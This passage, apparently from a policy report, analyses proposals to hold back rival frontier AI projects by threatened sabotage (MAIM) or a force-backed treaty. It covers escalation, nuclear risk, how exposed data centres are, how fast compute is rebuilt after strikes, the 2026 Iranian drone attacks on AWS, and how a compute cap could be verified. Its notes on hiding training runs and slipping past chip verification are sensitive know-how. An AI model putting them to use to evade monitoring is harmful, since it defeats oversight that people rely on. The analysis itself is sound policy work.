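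James Fearon, who built one of the bargaining models, doubts that AGI would produce a large shift in power between nuclear-armed states. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not give any state a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect their controls from outside networks. Even a state with a very large economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

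If Fearon is right, the motive for attack is weaker than Hendrycks and his co-authors think, but it does not disappear. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government could attack to stop a breakthrough that was never going to happen.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument for sabotage into three claims and gives the first about a 70 per cent chance of being true. If each of the other two also had a 70 per cent chance, given that the earlier claims were true, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all three were true.

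### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power deters the others from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that might achieve it. They claim that this deterrent already exists because rivals have a strong motive to interfere and AI projects are easy to disrupt.

A state could respond in escalating steps. It would start with espionage and go on to covert sabotage, such as interfering with the training of a model. The next steps are open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally the threat of wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to stop before the damage grows.

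Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect this deterrent to be stable on its own. They want the powers to explain to each other what would provoke each response, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend that states build large data centres far from cities, agree on which projects are threatening and which are acceptable, and let inspectors check. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation.

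The claim that deterrence already exists is hard to test, because successful deterrence and a lack of interest in attacking look the same from outside. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If so, the threat of sabotage is not deterring them yet, perhaps because no government has made that threat clearly.

The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that nuclear deterrence became stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, and instead compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

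That comparison makes MAIM a clear case of limited enforcement, but it has become less encouraging since Hendrycks and Khoja published it in September 2025. At that point the United States had bombed Iran in a single short campaign, but five months later it went back to war. They could reply that they want only some years of delay, until states can move to a better system, and that Iran has not visibly resumed enrichment. Even so, the comparison is limited because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

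They also argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. This would be a large change in the law, because training an AI system is neither an armed attack nor a sign that one is about to begin. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger.

### A treaty backed by force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thinks that building superintelligence soon would probably lead to human extinction. It wants states to agree on a limit well before anyone gets close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, proposed an early version of this in *TIME* magazine in 2023, calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter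 by airstrike", a passage that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes how MIRI would prepare for such a moratorium. Governments would first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work if they decided to. This would include controls on specialised chips and ways to check what known data centres were doing. A worldwide halt could follow, and might last for decades while researchers learned how to continue safely. In late 2025 MIRI published a draft agreement that would cap the training of AI systems, verify the cap by inspection and keep force as a last resort.

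Such a treaty would resemble voluntary arms control among its members, but it would be limited enforcement against a country that had never joined. It could not by itself make an attack on that country lawful. The Security Council could authorise an attack, but the United States and China can both veto its decisions, so it could not authorise one against either of these two leading AI powers without that power's consent.

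Barnett and Scher rate how much of each major danger four possible futures would involve.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

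Barnett and Scher, who made these judgements, favour a halt but admit that a global one is not politically feasible at present. The low risk of war in the first row depends on the major powers agreeing to the halt and would not apply to a coalition that tried to impose a halt on China or the United States.

Supporters of MAIM and supporters of a treaty disagree more about what should come first than about the use of force. Hendrycks and Khoja think that rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations, and that fear of sabotage would give them a reason to accept inspection. Barnett and Scher think that mutual threats could become something close to the off switch they propose if states added monitoring and dismantled some data centres and chip plants. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the major naval powers scrapped warships.

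*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds an economic argument for enforcement. In an unregulated race, caution slows a developer down, but if breaking the rules costs more than following them, careful developers gain an advantage over reckless ones.

### Where to draw the line

A threat works only if the target knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest acting when a rival has a large number of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, because a state at that point might be very close to a decisive advantage. Developers would also approach the threshold in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A company that trains a model to program better is probably also making it better at AI research, even if it does not intend to. Even the developers cannot reliably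 predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep growing after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by bringing down the power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". States could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through talks or, if necessary, an early, mild act of sabotage.

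This reply is only partly convincing. AI companies routinely improve their models, whereas shutting down another country's power grid is not a routine act. Courts decide what "reasonable" means, but no court could settle a dispute between the United States and China over whether a research project had become too autonomous.

MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. An early line is easier to see, but it also stops more harmless work. A state would have to threaten force over a project that might never have become dangerous, which might make its threat less credible.

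### Seeing a rival's progress

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised MAIM within weeks of its publication. In Mazarr's later summary, they argued that a government is unlikely to have good enough intelligence about a rival's progress to justify starting a war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to admit inspectors. MIRI considers this circular, because a state has to see a violation before it can punish one, and under this plan it can see violations only after its threats have got inspectors into the rival's data centres. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would start with ordinary espionage, which they already conduct, and add methods such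 as checking where chips are located.

A harder problem is that inspectors might learn too much. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical and closely connected. Checking a ban on the military uses would therefore expose a country's military and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in Iraq. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to have distinguishing features, such as separate hardware. MIRI's cap would restrict both military and civilian training, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart, but the economic cost would be much higher.

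Barnett and Scher note that MAIM would also require AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage. It is hard to see how a company could weaken its defences against one group of skilled intruders without weakening them against others.

### Striking a nuclear-armed state

The United States and China would be the main targets of any threat against frontier AI, and both have nuclear weapons, unlike any of the states targeted in the earlier cases of limited enforcement. In Powell's bargaining model, no shift in power is large enough to justify a war that destroys half of what the two sides are fighting over. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than that. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is therefore credible only if the attacker believes the fighting would stay limited.

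The acceptable risk of nuclear war depends heavily on this belief, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government considers domination by a rival half as bad as nuclear war, and expects a strike to cut the chance of domination by 10 percentage points. It gains from striking only if the strike carries less than a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war. If the strike would only delay the rival, cutting the chance of domination by 2 points, the acceptable risk falls to 1 per cent.

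Rehman and colleagues also doubt that either side could do enough damage. Mazarr argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an attacker could choose from many weaker measures, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to put underground, on companies with poor security and on fragile supply chains.

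Those measures may not always be available. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI projects to become much harder to sabotage as the stakes rise, partly because AI systems could find and fix flaws in their own software. Missiles might then be the only option left. A state might fire them at a data centre because it mistakenly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there, and set off a nuclear war. But an unrestrained race to AGI could also lead to nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know which is riskier.

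### The pressure to strike early

A state that intends to stop a rival's project has to act before the project succeeds, because a rival with a superintelligence might be able to block any attack. Since nobody can tell exactly when the project will succeed, each side has a reason to act too soon. Mazarr quotes the earlier RAND critique's warning that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

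The strength of the pressure depends largely on how fast a recursion runs. Suppose a state takes four weeks to notice one, then tries covert sabotage and a cyberattack, waiting three weeks after each for its rival to back down. It would consider bombing ten weeks after the recursion began. If the recursion takes a year, the state has time to warn its rival at every step. If it takes six weeks, it will end while the state is still waiting to see whether its rival backs down after the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years, but they cite David Abecassis of MIRI, who fears that a recursion could take days or weeks. If he is right, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspection to enforce an earlier limit.

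They also argue that the pressure comes from the race itself. Without MAIM, states would still fear a rival's breakthrough, but they would have no agreed escalation ladder to restrain them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study based on a series of game models, gives some support to each side. Mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in these models, a stable outcome that neither player can improve by changing course alone. But the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes it less stable. When Root adds shared dangers, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, the players may have reason to cooperate.

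Experts disagree about whether a slower race would help. In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety. Enforced limits would lengthen the period of uncertainty that Kreps warns about.

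Other RAND researchers would remove the incentive to attack by making attacks useless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect its own by dispersing, hiding and strengthening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. This approach conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. If both sides successfully protected their projects, neither could impose a limit on the other by force.

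Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment when one country could dominate the rest. If he is wrong, resilience would protect the most dangerous project along with the others.

### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

Sabotage may be a weak deterrent even when it succeeds. Rehman and colleagues, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged. It might as well continue and hope not to be stopped. A state that halted would also have to trust that its rival was not continuing in secret, which is a new version of the assurance dilemma.

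MIRI's essay reports that American and Chinese players in tabletop exercises often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. Both sides slowed down, but MIRI had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. It admits that the sample is small. MIRI argues that if sabotage only delays a project, a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears being dominated will accept the delay and continue. The attacker would then need to threaten punishment well beyond the AI programme, which makes a wider war more likely.

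Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection instead of research, and it may choose safer methods if it knows a recursion is the most likely trigger for an attack.

States that expect sabotage may also hide their projects, as Iraq did after the bombing of Osirak. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could agree in advance not to build data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and could start tracking AI chips before anyone has a reason to hide them. They also ask whether sabotage can be repeated for long, since each attack uses up a method and teaches the target how to defend itself.

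Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a heavily protected project as confirmation that a rival had hostile intentions. This inference is dangerous because a company may strengthen its defences to keep out thieves, and a government that has heard threats of sabotage has good reason to strengthen its own, whatever its plans. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to its bombed sites is similarly ambiguous.

### Where governments stand

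Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly adopted anything like MAIM. MIRI asked in 2025 why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects if the danger was so great. Mazarr answers that neither side seems to see the competition in these terms. American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that intelligence analysts in both countries are already alert to the danger and preparing for it. Such preparations would be secret, so their absence from public documents is weak evidence that they are not happening.

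The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that the United States and its allies must win the AI race. A government with that aim has little reason to propose a limit that would also apply to itself.

According to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. Such talks could let them explain an accident or a cyberattack before it led to retaliation. But they have not agreed to cap training or to let each other inspect data centres, so neither government has a limit to enforce.

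## How an AI programme differs from a weapons programme as a target

The United States and China have not agreed on any limits on AI, but either might still try to impose limits on the other. It would have to find the right buildings, keep them out of use long enough to matter, and check that the work had not moved elsewhere. Israel and the United States faced the same tasks with Iran's enrichment plants. Some of these tasks would be easier against a frontier AI programme, and others much harder.

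Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers called weights. The weights are the finished product, like the enriched uranium from a centrifuge plant. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, corresponds to the centrifuges.

### How visible the sites are

The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers are planning bigger ones, including a 5-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates that would cover 26 square kilometres, nearly half the area of Manhattan, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Sites of this size need their own substations and rows of cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, which satellites can detect. Sam Winter-Levy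 of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "soft targets" that appear on Google Maps and are hard to protect against drones.

Barnett and Scher think that rivals can probably see and sabotage frontier AI projects well enough at present, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Iran, by contrast, could finish enriching its uranium with 174 centrifuges in a modest workshop. Outsiders also cannot tell from looking at a data centre what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or process a bank's payments.

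A developer could split a training run between several sites, but this is difficult because the chips constantly exchange results, and links between cities are much slower than links inside a building. *DiLoCo* (Google DeepMind, 2023) reported that eight separate groups of machines could train a small model as well as a single cluster could, while exchanging 500 times less data. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread over three continents. Meta's largest open model that year had 405 billion, so the experiment is weak evidence that anyone could train a frontier model on small, scattered sites. But large companies can already link big data centres for training. Splitting a run between ten sites of 100 megawatts would give an attacker ten targets instead of one, though each would still be large enough to find.

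War has made some data centre owners less open about their sites. Oracle executive Cormac Watters said the company was reluctant to say where all its new data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia were, in case "bad actors" found them (The National, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The UAE is considering splitting its 5-gigawatt campus into a network of sites across the country (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Iraq also dispersed its nuclear programme after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, but data centres are harder to disguise than centrifuge halls because of their need for power and cooling.

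### Who makes the parts

Advanced AI chips come from far fewer suppliers than uranium centrifuges, which Iran makes itself and Libya ordered by the thousand from a smuggling network. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the fast memory the chips need.

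Governments can therefore slow an AI programme without bombing it. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) describes the UAE's dependence on American chips. The country's two main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, can buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that, they may have to become American companies to keep this access, and Washington has not explained what that would involve. They have no obvious alternative, because no rival chip yet matches Nvidia's best for training, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approval.

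Only a government with power over the suppliers can use such controls. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. China has no comparable control over the chips that American developers buy, although it supplies some of the raw materials. Controls also leave the buyer with the chips it already has and give it a reason to develop its own. Huawei, for example, designs AI chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes with older machines.

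A government without that power might consider attacking TSMC's factories, but destroying them would cut off almost everyone's chip supply, including its own if it still relied on TSMC. A government that had already lost access to the chips would have less reason to hold back.

### Whether the product can be copied

Destroying a cylinder of enriched uranium leaves the target with less uranium, but an AI model's weights are information, which the target can copy as often as it likes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a developer could send a copy abroad in about 13 minutes. If an attacker then destroyed every chip at the training site, the developer would still have the model.

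IAEA-style accounting also wouldn't work for AI models, because they can be copied. Iran's missing uranium has a known mass, so inspectors could at least compare what they found with what they expected. If a state claimed to have deleted a model, inspectors could watch it erase every copy it disclosed without establishing that no others existed.

Methods also survive an attack. Published papers remain available everywhere, and a company's unpublished techniques are in its code and its employees' memories. Some developers also publish their models' weights. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best models overall. Even a developer that lost every copy of a leading model could therefore download a replacement about as good as the best models of four months earlier.

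Open models' four-month lag behind closed models may not last. It is measured largely by tests, and a model can do better on tests than in practical work. Some open developers may also learn from the outputs of closed models, so open models could fall further behind if the leading companies slowed down or restricted access.

Copies of a model are also of limited use without chips to run them. A single server may be able to run one copy, but the automated research that Hendrycks and Khoja fear would need a great many running at once. An attack on data centres would reduce that number even if it destroyed no weights. Bombing compute is a poor way to deprive a state of an existing model, but it could limit how much the state can do with that model and delay the next one.

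### How fast capacity returns

A developer that has lost half its compute can buy more chips, but it can also find ways to do the same work with fewer. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of g each year, and that an attack destroys a share s of the developer's compute. Without any new chips, the developer can again produce that result in the original time after

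t = ln[1/(1 − s)] / ln g years.

If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer that has lost half its compute makes up the loss in about 7.6 months. If it falls sixfold a year, recovery takes about 4.6 months.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Half of compute lost | Three-quarters lost | Nine-tenths lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12 months | 24 months | 40 months |
| Threefold | 7.6 months | 15 months | 25 months |
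| Sixfold | 4.6 months | 9.3 months | 15 months |

Estimates of the annual fall in compute requirements vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. On this calculation, a developer that lost half its compute would recover in the same time, because it would then need only half as much compute for the same performance.

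The calculation assumes that progress continues at its old pace, but researchers need compute to test new methods. If losing half its compute made each improvement take the developer twice as long, a threefold gain would take two years and recovery about 15 months instead of 7.6. A developer that could read about other companies' methods would slow down less. The calculation also assumes that the engineers survive and that the improvements work on the largest models as well as on smaller ones.

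This recovery only returns the developer to the position it held on the day of the attack. Without the attack, it could have used the same improved methods on twice as many chips. Until it replaces the chips, it therefore stays about 7.6 months behind where it would have been. That lag might be useful to an attacker that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but one that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence has gained only a few months.

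Centrifuges improve much more slowly than AI. Iran's IR-6 centrifuge does perhaps five or six times as much work as the country's first model, but Iran took more than a decade to bring it into regular use. At a threefold annual gain, AI developers would achieve a similar improvement in about a year and a half.

The time needed to replace the hardware depends on what the attacker destroyed. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had turned an existing factory in Memphis into a large AI data centre in 122 days. TSMC announced its first Arizona chip factory in 2020 but did not begin large-scale production there until late 2024. A data centre's owner could therefore rebuild within months if it could still buy chips, while a country that lost its chip factories would probably need years to replace them.

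### What Iranian drones did to Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another drone exploded near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a company that rents out computing on a very large scale (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

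AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones no more than 100 kilometres apart, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). A region can normally keep working if one zone fails, but the Iranian strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. Several large banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery firm, reported disruption.

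Goel (2026) reported in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* that AWS began repairing the buildings while changing its software so that some services could run before the repairs were finished. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. AWS also lost a second zone in its Bahrain region that month, which took the whole region offline.

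*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS said on 15 September it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and did not expect to give another update on Bahrain until early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups if they had them. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a second-hand Czech account, says that Careem moved to another region overnight and announced the next day that it had fully restored its service.

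Customers with copies of their data elsewhere could recover much faster than the buildings could be repaired. A developer could also recover its model weights quickly, but only if it had copied them elsewhere before the attack. Moving a large training run would be harder than moving a delivery app, because AWS had spare capacity in other regions, while few companies have a spare gigawatt of AI chips.

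The attacks show that cheap weapons can disable commercial data centres for months, but Iran was not trying to enforce a limit on AI. Its Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment on the claim. The Guards did not demand that anyone stop training models or make them less capable, so the attacks do not show whether a developer facing such a demand would comply, hide its work or rebuild.

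Iran's later threats were closer to enforcement. In October 2026 the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and told governments and companies in the region not to provide money, land or energy to AI firms that were helping Iran's enemies. "Assist them and face our enforcement," he wrote. The threat is conditional, but it depends on whom the AI firms work for, not on what their models can do. EnterpriseAM reports that construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, although some developers' boards have become more cautious about investing further.

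### Separating civilian from military use

Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, yet states have agreed to limit some and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains much of this difference with two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Technologies that are cheap to adopt and useful for many tasks tend to be highly integrated.

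Inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), and they are more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used (high integration). If a technology has both traits, an agreement needs the kind of inspection that states are least willing to accept. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in this "dead zone". They sorted 24 weapons technologies by the two variables, which produced 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

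| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Prospects for a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Best |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Possible, usually with intrusive inspection |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Possible, with restricted inspection or none |
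| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, armed drones, modern biotechnology | Worst |

States did agree to ban biological weapons, which fall into the last group, but the convention has serious verification problems. Civilian uranium enrichment is hard to distinguish from military enrichment because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But enrichment has few uses, so inspectors at a plant learn little about a country's tanks, aircraft or wider economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also recognised that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. Iraq fits this pattern less well, because investigating its weapons programmes also exposed details of Saddam Hussein's personal security.

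An outsider might need access to an AI system's inner workings to learn what the system is for, and governments and companies would be reluctant to give that access. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect international limits on military AI to fail even if governments become more certain about what the technology can do.

The history of rockets suggests that a technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so it demanded inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites. The United States could now tell them apart by satellite, so it stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries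 agreed on limits.

Civilian and military satellite technology became harder to tell apart over time. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. AI is currently more like these later satellites. States could try to make military AI easier to distinguish by running it on separate hardware, but they would give up the savings and speed of using commercial systems.

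The forecast for AI applies less directly to a limit on compute. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, and inspectors checking a cap on all large training runs would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, rather than military from civilian use. They do say, though, that most of the technologies they left out would fall into the dead zone. Where states cannot verify limits on a technology, Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreeing rules on its use, but states could then respond only after a violation had done its damage. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but for a government that fears a rival's first superintelligence, the response would come too late.

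### Verifying a limit on compute

Most proposals for verification start with chips, because inspectors can count chips but not copies of model weights. Governments could register advanced chips at the factory and record each sale. A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering timed messages from a trusted server. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. Inspectors could compare these records with a site's electricity use.

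*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips regularly save snapshots of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Developers would keep a record of every large training run, and inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with those records. If a secret run used 5 per cent of the chips at a site, a sample of 100 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. If it used 1 per cent, the chance would fall to about 63 per cent. The method needs a nearly complete register, because inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about. Inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem when they had to account for weapons without reliable records.

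Researchers have tested ways of checking training records on small language models. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country its chips were in. No government is publicly known to have used any of these methods to verify a limit on another government's AI training. Barnett and Scher's agenda lists about 400 research questions on AI governance, including how to monitor known compute, which compute would need monitoring after a halt, and how long a country would need to make its own chips.

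A limit would also need frequent tightening. Suppose each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A gigawatt site can then run about 670,000 chips. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, a training run that needs the whole site today would need only about 10,000 chips in less than four years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, that would take a little over two years. Those 10,000 chips would draw 15 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, and would be much easier to hide. A ban on research into better methods could slow this, but inspectors would find such research even harder to detect than a small data centre.

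Inspections would probably expose more valuable secrets in AI programmes than in nuclear ones. An inspector with access to a model's weights might be able to copy the entire product, whereas an IAEA inspector cannot leave with a country's uranium. Inspectors could also learn about customers' data, unpublished methods, and the power and cooling systems that an attacker would need to hit. Even the location of a data centre can be sensitive, as Oracle's caution in the Gulf suggests.

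The trade-off between transparency and security is more severe for some checks than for others. Inspectors who see only chip counts, locations and electricity use learn little about a model, but they also learn little about whether a training run is permitted. Shavit's method could reveal more about the run while keeping the weights hidden, because inspectors could compare digital fingerprints of snapshots of the weights instead of the snapshots themselves. But each government would have to trust chips and checking equipment that the other side might have tampered with. The method also would not hide the site's location from an attacker.

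### What carries over

The table compares frontier AI with the weapons programmes that states have tried to limit by force, mainly uranium enrichment.

| Finding about weapons programmes | Does it carry over to frontier AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can find and hit large, fixed sites | Yes, for now | Frontier training needs huge amounts of power and cooling, but more efficient methods may shrink the sites |
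| Small enrichment plants are easy to hide | Only partly | A workshop cannot train a frontier model today, but a 15-megawatt site might match today's models within a few years |
| Suppliers can slow a programme by withholding parts | Yes, more strongly | Very few firms make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, though only some governments can put pressure on them |
| Material that survives an attack shortens recovery | Yes, more strongly | A developer can keep copies of weights anywhere, but needs chips to use them on a large scale |
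| Delay depends mainly on how fast the target rebuilds | Only partly | Better methods can make up for lost chips before the target replaces them |
| Inspectors can account for the dangerous material | No for weights, possibly for chips | Nobody can prove that no copy of a model remains, and registers of chips are still largely proposals |
| Inspectors can check civilian plants without learning much about other military forces | Probably not | The same chips and models serve many civilian and military purposes |
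| Inspection can help an attacker | Yes, probably more | Inspectors could learn where to strike and might also be able to copy the model |
| Targets disperse after an attack | Probably | The UAE is considering a more dispersed campus after wartime attacks, but no state has yet responded to an attack meant to enforce an AI limit |
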